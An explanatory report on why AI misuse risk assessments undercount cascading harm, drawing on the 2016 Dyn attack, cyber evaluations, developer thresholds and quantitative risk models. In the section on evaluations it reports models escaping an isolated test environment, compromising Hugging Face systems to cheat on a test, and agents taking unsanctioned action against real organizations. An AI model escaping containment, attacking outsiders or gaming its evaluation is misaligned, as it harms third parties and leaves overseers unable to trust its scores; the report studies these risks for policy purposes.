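# Why misuse risk assessments underestimate harm when small disruptions cascade in coupled systems

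## What is the difference between intended harm and realized harm?

A misuse risk assessment estimates how much damage people could do by deliberately using an AI system to cause harm. AI developers, governments and outside researchers produce these assessments, largely to decide how strong a model's safeguards should be. They have to choose whether to count only the damage an attacker intends or all the damage that follows from the attack, including losses to people the attacker never thought about. A 2016 cyberattack, well before today's AI models, shows how much the two can differ.

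On October 21, 2016, attackers overwhelmed Dyn, a New Hampshire company that matched the names people type into a browser to the numerical addresses computers use. For several hours, Twitter, Amazon, PayPal, Netflix and many other sites were unreachable or only intermittently reachable. One of the attackers, a minor at the time, pleaded guilty in 2020. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Individual Pleads Guilty to Participating in Internet-of-Things Cyberattack in 2016*, a press release that draws on court documents, describes the aim as taking Sony's PlayStation Network, an online gaming service, offline for a sustained period. Sony estimated that it lost about $2.7 million in net revenue. Dyn, Southern New Hampshire University and other organizations and individuals also lost money through missed advertising revenue and repair costs.

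Intended harm is the damage the attacker was trying to cause, here an outage at one gaming service. Realized harm is all the damage that followed, to anyone, whether or not the attacker wanted it. Each can include damage that the other doesn't. The attackers hoped for a sustained outage but caused several hours of trouble, so Sony may have suffered less than they wished, while a university unconnected to gaming suffered a loss they hadn't planned. Nobody can work out from the press release how many times larger the realized harm was, because its only dollar figure is for Sony, the target. The other affected companies together very probably lost more than Sony, but this is a judgment based on the breadth of the outage, not a measurement.

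The damage spread because the victims shared a supplier. Twitter did not need the PlayStation Network to work, but both needed Dyn. Coupled systems depend on one another, so a failure in one can disturb the next. A cascade is a chain of failures in which each helps cause the next. The Dyn cascade had few steps but affected many businesses. The directory service faltered, its customers' sites became unreachable, and the businesses behind them lost revenue. These failures all occurred in information technology, the computers that handle data. Failures in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps, freezers and generators, can spoil goods or injure people.

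Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system by a person to cause harm. Uplift is how much an AI system increases an attacker's ability, or the expected harm (average harm per year, with each outcome weighted by its probability), compared with not having the system. Mirai, the software behind the Dyn attack, roughly illustrates uplift without AI. Mirai's creator published the code a few weeks before the attack, and copycats began running their own versions. Bursztein's *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet* reports that a research team found 33 separate clusters of control servers with no infrastructure in common. The code gave most copycats only a little extra ability, but a handful, including the one that attacked Dyn, became strong enough to take down a major website.

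### How an attacker's intent becomes known

A guilty plea is about the best evidence of intent an outsider can get, but this one took four years to arrive. In the first days, a group called the New World Hackers claimed responsibility, WikiLeaks suggested that its supporters might have been involved, and a well-known hacker blamed Russia. The security firm Flashpoint thought these stories "dubious" and "likely to be false", according to IBTimes UK's *Mirai botnet hackers unleash cyber turf war, enslave Chinese firm's surveillance cameras*. Five days after the attack, Vanian (2016) reported in *Top U.S. Intelligence Chief Says Non-State Actors Behind Massive Web Hack* that James Clapper, the US director of national intelligence, thought a non-state actor was probably responsible. His view narrowed down who had done it but didn't establish what they wanted.

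If a political group attacked Dyn to take down the web's best-known sites, then it intended most of the realized harm, and the attack is not an example of harm overshooting intent.

Flashpoint inferred the attackers' intent from their targets. It found that the infrastructure used against Dyn had also attacked a well-known gaming company, and it linked the recent Mirai attacks, with "moderate confidence", to users of an English-language hacking forum. Computerworld's *Was the Dyn DDoS attack actually a script kiddie v. PSN?* summarized Flashpoint's view that taking out Dyn might have been overkill to get at one of its customers. According to the trade publication CIO Dive, *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) found that every address under attack belonged to the PlayStation Network, and that the same attackers had gone after Xbox Live and other gaming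 services at around the same time. Bursztein, a co-author, concluded that the famous sites were collateral damage in "a war between gamers". The plea three years later supported the researchers' conclusion, which is encouraging, but one confirmed inference is weak evidence that intent can generally be inferred from targets.

Attackers' statements in court can also be unreliable evidence of the harm they intended. Another Mirai operator, whose version of the software knocked out 900,000 home routers in Germany, said at trial that he had never meant them to stop working and only wanted to control them quietly. Bursztein repeats this without objection, and it is plausible, since a dead router was no use to the operator. But a defendant also has a reason to disown the worst of the damage. Ransom notes and extortion demands are clearer evidence of motive, but no better evidence of how much harm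 the sender expects. In one alleged case that Bursztein mentions, the sender demanded about £75,000 from Lloyds bank to call off an attack. The demand doesn't show how much disruption the sender expected if the bank refused.

In most cases the attacker neither confesses nor is identified. The fullest count comes from START's *Significant Multi-Domain Incidents against Critical Infrastructure (SMICI) Dataset* (2023), in which terrorism researchers at the University of Maryland collected 524 cyber incidents against critical infrastructure between 1992 and July 2021. They could attribute 12 percent to states and 7 percent to non-state actors. They identified the non-state actors mainly where police had announced an arrest or the attackers had named themselves. Yet the researchers assigned a motive, such as financial gain or destruction, in at least 398 incidents. Since only about 100 incidents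 have an identified attacker, they must have coded a motive for roughly 300 without knowing who was responsible.

Many of those codings are probably correct, since a ransom demand usually makes the purpose fairly clear. But a motive is much less specific than an intended harm. "Financial gain" doesn't indicate how long an outage the extortionist intended, and none of START's five motive labels (including espionage, hacktivism and proof of concept) records how much damage the attacker sought. Anyone comparing intended with realized harm across hundreds of incidents will therefore have to estimate the intended harm.

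### Three claims in one

The view that misuse assessments underestimate harm when small disruptions cascade combines three claims. Each could be false while the other two are true, and each needs different evidence.

We can check the claim that assessors model intended harm by reading their assessments to see what they count. The claim could easily be wrong in particular cases. For example, a modeler who takes damage figures from records of past attacks may include some spillover without having decided to. Spillover is loss that falls on people or firms other than the one attacked.

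The Dyn attack does not show that realized harm is larger than intended harm on average, because attacks also fall short. IBTimes UK reported no apparent disruption at the gaming company that Flashpoint identified as a second target, so the same infrastructure caused far more harm than intended in one case and apparently failed in the other. People write long retrospectives about the attacks that overshoot, and the datasets have a similar bias. START includes an incident only if it had a disruptive or damaging effect in the physical world, which leaves out every attempt that had no effect.

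American courts face both kinds of mismatch when they calculate financial loss at sentencing. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Computer Crimes* (2025) explains that the federal sentencing guidelines define intended loss as the financial harm the defendant purposely sought to inflict, even if it was impossible or unlikely to occur. Actual loss is the reasonably foreseeable financial harm that resulted. Courts generally use whichever is greater. For offenses under the main computer crime statute, actual loss covers any reasonable cost to any victim, foreseeable or not, including revenue lost because a service was interrupted. Under that rule, the losses of Dyn's other customers would count in full.

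Goldstein (2022), a criminal defense lawyer, describes a case in which intended harm exceeded realized harm. A defendant named Banks had tried to take $324,000 from a company called Gain Capital through fraudulent deposits, and the dispute was whether his sentence should reflect that sum or the amount the company actually lost. The federal appeals court held that "loss" meant actual loss. The general rule, which uses the greater of intended and actual loss, is a reasonable way to judge blame. It would be a bad way to forecast harm, because it would count the full harm of attacks that did more damage than intended, but count failed attacks at whatever the attacker had hoped for. A forecast of realized harm has to count failed attacks at the harm they actually caused, which lowers the average.

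Suppose 100 attackers each try to cause $1 million of damage. Sixty cause none, 39 cause the $1 million they intended, and one sets off a cascade that costs $200 million.

- Intended harm: 100 × $1 million = $100 million
- Realized harm: (60 × $0) + (39 × $1 million) + $200 million = $239 million

The average attack did more than twice the intended damage because one of the 100 attacks set off a cascade. The other 99 did no more damage than intended, and most did none, so their average was about $0.39 million, well below the intended amount. An assessor who allowed for failure by multiplying the 40 successes by an assumed average damage of $1 million each (the harm per success) would estimate $40 million and miss about five-sixths of the total.

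The harm from a typical attack is a poor guide to the average harm across all attacks. When rare, very large events make up much of the total, the distribution of sizes has what statisticians call a heavy tail. Whether realized harm exceeds intended harm on average may then depend on a few extreme cases that a short record could easily lack. Even if nearly all of a thousand ordinary attacks did less harm than intended, an average calculated from them could still be wrong.

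The last claim is that the shortfall is large enough to change a decision. Developers often commit to stronger safeguards once a model reaches a set level of ability, called a capability threshold. If a model is far below or far above the threshold, doubling the estimated damage changes nothing. The correction matters most when a decision is close and someone is using the damage estimate to make it. If no one uses the estimate, even a tenfold error doesn't affect policy, though it is still a flaw in the assessment.

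### Where the usual categories leave a case like Dyn

Researchers who catalog AI harms commonly sort them by whether anyone intended them. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) identifies six mechanisms of harm and classifies three as intentional and three as unintentional. Hoffmann, a research fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), derived them from more than 200 reviewed cases in the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit collection that depends on press reports, and then checked the list against a random sample of 200 incidents.

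If the Dyn attackers had used a general-purpose AI model to help them, which mechanism would cover the losses of the university and the other bystanders?

| Mechanism | Source of the harm | Does it cover the bystanders' losses? |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design (intentional) | A developer builds the system for a harmful purpose | No, the developer built a general-purpose model |
| AI misuse (intentional) | A user turns the system to harm against the developer's intentions | The attack fits, but nobody was aiming at the bystanders |
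| Attacks on AI systems (intentional) | A cyberattack on the AI system leads to harm | No, the AI was the attackers' tool |
| AI failures (unintentional) | Errors, malfunctions or bias | No, the model did what its users asked |
| Failures of human oversight (unintentional) | A team of people and machines fails to catch a problem | No, the people in charge wanted an attack |
| Integration harm (unintentional) | A working system has harmful side effects in its setting | The side effect fits, but the category excludes misuse |

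Two mechanisms come close to fitting this case, one intentional and one unintentional. The act was intentional but much of the harm was not, and a scheme that gives each mechanism one label for both act and harm has no obvious place for that combination. Hoffmann acknowledges in the limitations section that intentionality is a spectrum, with negligence and reckless disregard somewhere in the middle. Several mechanisms can also operate at once, and systems built for harm can cause "unintended or excessive harm". The two-way split is meant to show which actor an intervention should target. For that purpose, it makes sense to classify the whole incident as misuse, since stopping the attackers would have spared the bystanders too. But using the same categories to add up damage can lead to an undercount. Bystanders might be left out of the total for intentional harm because no one meant to hurt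 them, and out of the total for unintentional harm because the incident was an attack.

The framework also counts damage as AI harm only if it is directly linked to what the AI system did. Hoffmann traces this link along a "chain of harm" from deployment to outcome. For Sony, the link would be easy to draw. But a small business might lose a day's advertising revenue because a website it relied on became unreachable after someone angry at a gaming network caused the site's directory service to fail. Reasonable people could disagree about whether that link is still "direct".

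Hoffmann's advice on assessing misuse covers only the act itself. Hoffmann advises evaluators to find out whether a model can perform a given malicious task, how well it performs it, and how much it adds to the methods an attacker already has (uplift, in the sense of extra ability). An evaluator could answer all three questions thoroughly for an attack on a gaming network and still not know that the attack would also take down Netflix.

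## What do evaluations of AI misuse measure?

Most evaluations of AI misuse measure whether a model, or a person using one, can complete a task that would help an attacker. The evaluator sets the task, decides what counts as success and stops scoring when the attempt ends. Developers then compare the results with their capability thresholds. Legislators define severity separately, in deaths and dollars. Somebody has to decide how much damage a success would do before a success rate can be converted into dollars, and the resulting estimate depends on who makes that decision and when.

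### Question sets and hacking puzzles

The simplest evaluation is a question-and-answer test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models before and after release, describes one in which testers ask a model hundreds of questions and score the answers automatically. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that by 2025 leading models had passed expert baselines on a variety of AISI's biology and chemistry tests. A high score is evidence that a model knows things an attacker might want to know, but not of how many people an attack would hurt.

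Even evaluations with realistic questions can miss unintended harm. In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) wrote 100 prompts of the kind an attacker might type to a chatbot while working, then checked whether the models complied and whether the answers were accurate. Compliance was high and accuracy moderate, which contributed to their view that this kind of help posed only moderate risk. That conclusion makes sense for harm the attacker intends. It is less clear for unintended harm, because an attacker who follows a wrong answer might break something they meant to leave alone, and accuracy scoring counts that answer only as a failure to help.

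Hacking puzzles test skill more directly. In the common "capture the flag" format, the solver proves success by retrieving hidden text. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that AISI moved beyond public puzzles of this type because they were unrealistic and too simple, and represented defensive monitoring poorly.

Newer task suites are much harder. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security testing firm Irregular, reports results from the firm's FrontierCyber suite, which uses real software and hardware. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 63 percent of the Easy challenges and 39 percent of the Hard ones, up from 14 and 17 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved a challenge in the top tier, Elite.

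These tiers rank how hard a challenge is for the attacker, not how much damage a solution could do. The Dyn attack relied on published code and did not require elite skill, but it still made Twitter and Netflix unreachable.

### Uplift trials

In a controlled uplift trial, one group of people attempts a task with an AI model and another group attempts it without one. The uplift is the difference in performance between the groups. The comparison matters because a model that scores well on an exam may add little to what people can already find online.

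CSIS describes two biology trials with very different results. In one, non-experts who used a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for a virus experiment, compared with people who had only the internet. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so the AI group's success rate was less than 4.7 times as high. For example, if 20 percent of the internet group had succeeded, the AI group's rate would be about 54 percent. The other trial, which tested mid-2025 models with 153 participants in a laboratory, found that AI had no significant effect on whether people completed a multistage procedure.

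Success in the first trial meant producing a document, and in the second it meant completing lab work. Together, the trials suggest that AI helped more with planning than with lab work, at least for novices using mid-2025 models. But even the second trial stopped well short of an attack, so any estimate of casualties would need other evidence.

CSIS wants evaluators to go beyond task scores and measure how much closer a model brings a particular actor to a particular harmful outcome. Its guide compares the outcome to a gate and the actor's resources to a ladder, with AI supplying some of the missing rungs. This is a better measure than task scores, but it still covers only progress toward the outcome. The guide states that the gate's height "does not denote how bad the outcome will be". Evaluators who follow the guide also name the harmful outcome before testing, so they do not score consequences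 that nobody thought to name.

### Cyber ranges

Tests on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks, come closest to a real attack. AISI uses them to measure whether a model can carry out an attack from start to finish without human help.

The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company. In April 2026 AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Mythos completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version of Mythos finished in 6 of 10 attempts and also solved Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, in 3 of 10. Counting steps is more informative than a simple pass or fail because it gives partial credit, but only for progress toward the attacker's goal.

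AISI then built Zero Energy, a much harder range that simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. The institute deliberately left a weak route into its earlier ranges for models to find, but it left none into Zero Energy. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, December 1, 2026) reports that the two OpenAI models succeeded in every run they completed. The time and cost figures below come from *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

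| Model | Runs solved | Median time per solve | Median cost per solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | No solves | No solves |

The five hours in Constantin's headline refers to GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which cost about $50. Twelve successes in twelve attempts is also a small sample. A model with a true success rate of 78 percent would succeed in all twelve about 5 percent of the time.

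Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives several reasons why the result could overstate how well the same models would do against a real company. AISI switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use. The range had automated security controls but no security team watching and responding. A setup error also gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI had intended, so they began roughly where an attacker with an existing foothold would. However, AISI regards the result as "a floor, not a ceiling", and thinks GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different prompting.

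All of these caveats concern the probability that an attack succeeds. Zero Energy was not built to measure the damage that would follow. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives the aim as testing whether models can discover and exploit an attack path on their own. The simulated company has no real users or cloud systems, and AISI kept internet access off throughout. No supplier, customer, hospital or other outside system depends on the company's network, so nothing the models did there could have set off a cascade.

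A good measurement of the success rate is valuable by itself, so the range doesn't also need to estimate the harm that would follow an attack. AISI is open about these limits. It would be a mistake, though, to treat "the model compromised the network" as a measure of harm.

Evaluations have themselves harmed outsiders, in ways their scores were not designed to record. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models undergoing an internal cyber evaluation had escaped their isolated test environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. According to CSIS, the models obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. AISI has also disclosed an incident in which agents in a routine cyber evaluation took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. Neither case is misuse, since no person set out to cause the harm. But the OpenAI case shows that a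 task score can leave out harm to outsiders, because if nobody had noticed the intrusion, its main effect on the evaluation might have been a better result.

### Does a capability score say anything about real-world impact?

Lukošiūtė and Swanda, both then at Cisco Systems, argue that capability tests measure much less of the risk than evaluators tend to assume. They divide a risk assessment into identifying a hazard, estimating how often it will occur, and estimating its consequences. Choosing a capability to test identifies the hazard. Running the test gives part of the frequency estimate, because attackers are more likely to use a model that works reliably. The rest of that estimate depends on whether attackers adopt the model, and estimating the consequences requires a separate analysis.

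Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example is phishing, in which fraudsters send deceptive messages to steal money or information. Several studies had shown that language models write convincing phishing emails. Yet the FBI's complaint center saw no notable rise in reported phishing in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. An industry group saw attacks rise gradually until March 2023 and then drop suddenly, a drop it attributed to the closure of a free domain name service. Lukošiūtė and Swanda reason that if losing a source of free web addresses cut attacks so sharply, writing the emails was probably never what limited phishing. They acknowledge that slow adoption could also explain the figures.

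The paper's evidence mostly suggests that capability scores *overstate* risk, which is a caveat for anyone who cites it to support the view that misuse assessments underestimate harm.

The part of the argument about adoption is also out of date, because attackers were plainly adopting AI by 2025. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI coding agent that year to extort 17 organizations within a month. Later in 2025, Anthropic found that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used AI to carry out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work in an espionage campaign.

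The half about consequences has held up better, since a newer and stronger model doesn't supply the missing analysis. But the replacement that Lukošiūtė and Swanda propose has a gap too. They name three factors that determine how severe misuse will be: who the attackers are, whether AI makes a new kind of attack possible, and whether it lets more people attack. Under the first, they reasonably say that impact is larger when a technology appeals to an actor who is very capable and "has the goal of causing lots of harm". But none of the three factors covers how many other people depend on the system under attack. An assessor using the framework on the Dyn attackers would have found modest goals and known techniques, and would probably have rated them as low impact.

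### How developers set their thresholds

Developers' safety frameworks are where a test result can lead to action. The largest companies have taken quite different approaches to cyber risk.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines its thresholds by capability. A model reaches the "High" level if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets. It reaches "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world critical systems without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and execute a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a high-level goal. OpenAI still used this definition of Critical in 2026, when it could not rule out that the forthcoming Astra model met it.

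Neither definition specifies an amount of harm. OpenAI considered harm earlier, when it decided which capabilities to track. It tracks a capability only if it sees a plausible causal path to "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Evaluators do not need to repeat this judgment for each model, so the evaluations account for cascades only if OpenAI included them in its threat model when it wrote the thresholds. The published rationale for Critical mentions catastrophe from attacks on military or industrial systems, while the rationale for High is mainly about the volume of existing kinds of attack.

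There is a good case for measuring capability, because testers can do it before anyone gets hurt, whereas forecasts of damage are hard to check. If a company sets the capability threshold low enough, it does not need an accurate damage estimate. Zero Energy is an example. OpenAI rated both GPT-6.2 models Critical for cybersecurity in November 2026, and AISI considers that its range results support the rating for GPT-6.2 Astra and its predecessor. Nobody had to estimate the damage from a successful attack to reach that conclusion. However, a capability threshold can miss a weaker model that can already set off a large cascade through an easy target.

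Under version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, dated September 2025, a model reaches the threshold if it gives enough uplift with high-impact cyberattacks for "additional expected harm at severe scale". Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) point out in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that, because this threshold depends on harm, the same model could meet OpenAI's High definition without meeting Google's. Expected harm is the right quantity for anyone worried about cascades, because it includes rare, very harmful outcomes. But the wording doesn't specify how much harm is severe or whether losses to third parties count. To apply the threshold, someone must estimate how much damage a measured ability would cause, usually by multiplying the number of attacks, the chance of success and the harm per success.

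Meta's 2025 framework also starts from outcomes. Jackson and colleagues summarize its cyber thresholds as scenarios such as automated attacks on hardened networks, the discovery of unknown flaws at scale and large-scale fraud. Of these, only fraud is itself a loss to victims. The other two are things an attacker achieves before causing a loss, and they look a lot like what OpenAI would call capabilities. A threshold based on outcomes can therefore cover an attacker's success but not the losses that follow.

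Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy listed destructive cyberattacks as a possible serious risk but left the threshold undecided. Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped the category. Anterola and colleagues note that Anthropic still evaluates cyber abilities, but that the policy does not commit it to applying safeguards in response to any result. Anthropic sets out cyber risk tiers in a separate compliance document. According to Jackson and colleagues, these tiers take account of novelty, persistence and the extent of automation. Those factors also describe the attack rather than the damage.

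### How the law defines severity

Legislators have been more willing to quantify harm. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both concern catastrophic risks from advanced models, which Anterola and colleagues summarize as risks of materially contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. In SB 53, the dollar figure applies to property damage from a single incident.

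OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet its obligations under the Californian law and the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which has signatories describe how they assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The company uses one definition for both, covering foreseeable and material risks of severe harm, including more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of property damage or losses from a single incident. Unlike the two state laws, OpenAI does not count serious injuries toward the 50.

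For cyber offense under the Code, OpenAI includes the risk that a model will let more people attack and the risk that it will significantly increase "the potential impact achieved" in an operation. The second risk allows an assessor to consider how far damage might spread. However, the tiers OpenAI uses to judge a model under this framework again describe ability, and the top tier repeats the Critical definition almost word for word.

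California's legal threshold for catastrophic harm, $1 billion, is far lower than the threshold for severe harm in the *Preparedness Framework*. A cascade that cost $5 billion would be catastrophic under the Californian law but would fall well short of the hundreds of billions that OpenAI calls severe. Ordinary attacks rarely cost close to $1 billion, so a cascade is one of the more plausible ways for a modest attack to cross the legal threshold. Leaving out the knock-on losses could therefore change whether such an attack is assessed as catastrophic.

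The result also depends on how an assessor counts incidents. Suppose an attack on a shared supplier costs 2,000 firms $600,000 each. The total of $1.2 billion passes the threshold if the assessor counts one incident, but no single loss comes close if the assessor counts 2,000. Counting one incident seems the more natural reading, since there was only one attack. It is less clear that lost advertising revenue, which was part of the loss after the Dyn attack, counts as damage to property. An assessor could also read "foreseeable" to exclude chains of failure that nobody had thought of, though an outage at a company that serves thousands of others is foreseeable.

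### Which instruments look at intent, capability or outcome?

| Instrument | What it counts | Main focus |
|---|---|---|
| Question sets and puzzles | Correct answers or solved challenges | Capability |
| Uplift trials | Difference in task success with and without AI | Capability |
| Cyber ranges | Steps or whole attacks completed | Capability |
| OpenAI's cyber thresholds | What the model can do to hardened targets | Capability |
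| Google DeepMind's cyber threshold | Additional expected harm | Outcome |
| Meta's cyber thresholds | Scenarios, from network attacks to fraud | Outcome, partly the attacker's own success |
| Anthropic's policy, version 3.0 | No cyber category | None |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Deaths, serious injuries and dollars of damage | Outcome |
| Lukošiūtė and Swanda's framework | Adoption by attackers, their skills and goals, and the novelty and reach of the technique | Partly intent |

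Evaluations mostly don't model harm, so the claim that assessors model intended harm is not quite right for them. In this table, the attacker's intent appears only as the goal that the tester assigns, and the score records whether the model reached it. An assessor who reads that an attack succeeded may then assume that it would do as much damage as the attacker wanted. If harm is undercounted, this happens when someone assigns a damage figure to that success.

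## How do risk models put a number on the damage?

Quantitative risk models estimate how many attacks people attempt in a year (N), what share of them succeed (P) and how much damage an average success does (h, the harm per success). Multiplying the three gives the expected harm:

Expected harm = N × P × h

A modeler calculates this twice, once for a world where attackers have no useful AI and once for a world where they do, and can then report the uplift as a ratio or in dollars. Capability tests mostly help estimate P, while the damage from a cascade belongs in h.

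Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts a year, 10 percent succeed and each success costs $1 million. Expected harm is $100 million a year. Now suppose that one success in every 100 sets off a cascade costing $1 billion, while the other 99 still cost $1 million each. Expected harm rises to $1.099 billion a year, and h, the average harm per success, rises from $1 million to about $11 million.

An AI model then doubles the success rate to 20 percent.

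| | Cascades left out | Cascades counted |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm without AI | $100 million | $1.1 billion |
| Expected harm with AI | $200 million | $2.2 billion |
| Uplift as a ratio | 2 | 2 |
| Uplift in dollars | $100 million | $1.1 billion |
| Chance of at least one $1 billion loss in a year, with AI | 0 | 87 percent |

Leaving out cascades doesn't change the ratio of harm with AI to harm without it. A developer who has promised to act when AI doubles the harm would therefore act whether or not the model counted cascades, but one who has promised to act at $1 billion of additional harm would act only if it did. The last row assumes that each success has an independent 1 percent chance of cascading.

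The ratio stays correct despite the missing cascades only when AI leaves h unchanged. If AI made each success more or less likely to cascade, the ratio would be wrong too. It can also be wrong in a model that adds up several kinds of attack, because leaving cascades out of one kind gives the others too much weight in the total.

Nobody has settled which kind of threshold to use. *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, raises the possibility of drawing the line where AI increases cybercrime by 10 percent. The underlying report, *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026), puts the worldwide cost of cybercrime at roughly $500 billion a year. On that baseline, a 10 percent rise is $50 billion, while $1 billion of extra damage is a rise of only 0.2 percent.

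### SaferAI's nine models

Few researchers have tried to put numbers on AI risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes the research on explicit risk estimates as limited, and notes that some work gives scores with little or no explanation of how they were derived. SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, has published one of the more detailed attempts, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). It presents nine models, each combining a type of attacker, a type of target and a method of attack.

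| Attacker | Target | What the attacker wants |
|---|---|---|
| Amateur | Small and mid-sized firms | To divert an invoice payment |
| One to three criminals | Organizations holding sensitive data | To extort money for stolen data |
| One to three criminals | Small and mid-sized firms | To sell stolen logins |
| Criminal group of about ten | Banks, retailers, telecom and internet companies | To disrupt a service, sometimes for ransom |
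| Criminal group of about ten | Small and mid-sized firms | A ransom of about $100,000 |
| Criminal group of about ten | Large firms | A ransom of about $1 million |
| State-level team | Smaller infrastructure operator | A regional outage that stops short of provoking full-scale retaliation |
| State-level team | Larger infrastructure operator | Billions in losses, again short of clear retaliation |
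| A leading state's top cyber unit | Defense contractor | Secret designs and plans |

They chose scenarios that were common in the historical record, realistic, distinct from one another and likely to change with AI. For simplicity, they expressed all harm in dollars, though they acknowledged that attacks on infrastructure can kill people.

To model ransomware attacks on smaller firms, Murray and colleagues started with about 700 criminal groups and individuals who use rented ransomware, then applied rough fractions for size, preferred victims and methods. That left about 10 groups of the relevant kind, with a plausible range of 1 to 40. They estimated the yearly attempts per group in three ways: a ceiling of 150 based on staff time, 350 based on past successes, and 400 based on the income needed to keep a group together. They settled on 200. Ten groups making 200 attempts each gives an N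 of 2,000.

To estimate how AI changes these figures, nine cybersecurity experts, out of 43 invited, judged what an attacker could do with a model that had reached a given score on two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. For each quantity, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. They then discussed their answers in a workshop and estimated again.

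This took so much work that the human experts covered only the one ransomware model. For the other eight, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, answer as five imaginary experts with different backgrounds. One human expert then checked the answers for implausible values.

The researchers fitted a probability curve to each estimate and ran a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a value from every curve and multiplies the values together. This produces a spread of possible totals instead of a single figure.

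In seven of the nine scenarios, AI at the level of late 2025 increased expected harm. The largest proportional increase was in phishing by amateurs. Total risk rose further when the researchers assumed an AI that could reliably complete every task in both benchmarks. That assumption is now the more relevant case, at least on Cybench, where the best score has risen from about 55 percent in the SaferAI work to about 93 percent in a July 2026 paper by Anterola and colleagues. No single factor drove the increases across all nine models. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

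The simulated experts were a poor substitute for people in estimating damage, the quantity that matters most for cascades. In the one model that both groups estimated, their probabilities differed from the human ones by 6 percent on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers and the damage were as much as 70 percent lower. When a baseline range had a long tail of high values, they also tended to replace it with a narrower, more symmetrical one, which lowered the average. Two scenarios came out *less* harmful with AI than without, partly for this reason and partly because the simulated experts thought AI tools would get in skilled attackers' way.

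### Which modeling choices leave damage out?

Murray and colleagues define the target as "a specified entity that experiences said harm", which leaves no obvious place for anyone else who gets hurt. In the ransomware model, the experts estimated damage as the ransom plus the cost of recovery, both of which fall on the firm attacked. Murray and colleagues also chose to infer the attacker's intent from the type of attacker and the method instead of treating it as a separate dimension of each scenario, but this matters less because intent isn't a term in the formula.

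Someone applying this approach to the Dyn attack would have to decide whether the target was Sony or Dyn. Either choice would leave out Netflix and the university.

The infrastructure scenarios are partial exceptions. The summary of the smaller one mentions "cascading effects on hospitals, telecoms, and regional manufacturing", so the modelers considered some knock-on effects. But they also assumed that the attacker wants limited damage and succeeds in limiting it. Neither scenario describes an attack that goes further than the attacker intended and provokes the retaliation the attacker hoped to avoid.

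A second source of missing damage is the rule that an attack succeeds only if every step does. To find P, the modelers multiply the probability of each step, given that the previous one worked:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

In the ransomware model, each step's most likely probability of success is between 50 and 100 percent. Multiplying these probabilities for every step up to the disruption of the victim's systems gives about 6.4 percent, so about 128 of 2,000 attempts a year succeed. The model counts damage only from those, although 60 percent of attempts get the attacker inside, so it leaves out more than 1,000 intrusions a year.

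An intruder who fails can still break something, or frighten the victim into shutting systems down. If one in 1,000 of those failed intrusions caused a $100 million disruption, they would add about $107 million a year to expected harm, compared with $128 million from 128 successes at $1 million each. These damage figures are invented, but failed attacks have caused damage. If the Mirai operator who knocked out German home routers told the truth about his aims, his attack failed, and a model built this way would have recorded no harm.

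The models also leave out partial success, since each step either works or doesn't. Murray and colleagues call this a first-order approximation and note that a partly successful step could raise the victim's recovery costs. An attack that disables a tenth of a company's computers might count as a full success, which overstates the damage, or as a failure, which understates it.

Finally, the modelers dropped scenarios in which hobbyists attack critical infrastructure, because hobbyists generally can't. This was reasonable for deliberate attacks made without much help from AI, but it overlooks that people can disrupt systems they never meant to reach. The assumption that hobbyists lack the skill is also weaker after GPT-6.2 Astra's results on Zero Energy, at least for attackers who can get around a model's safeguards.

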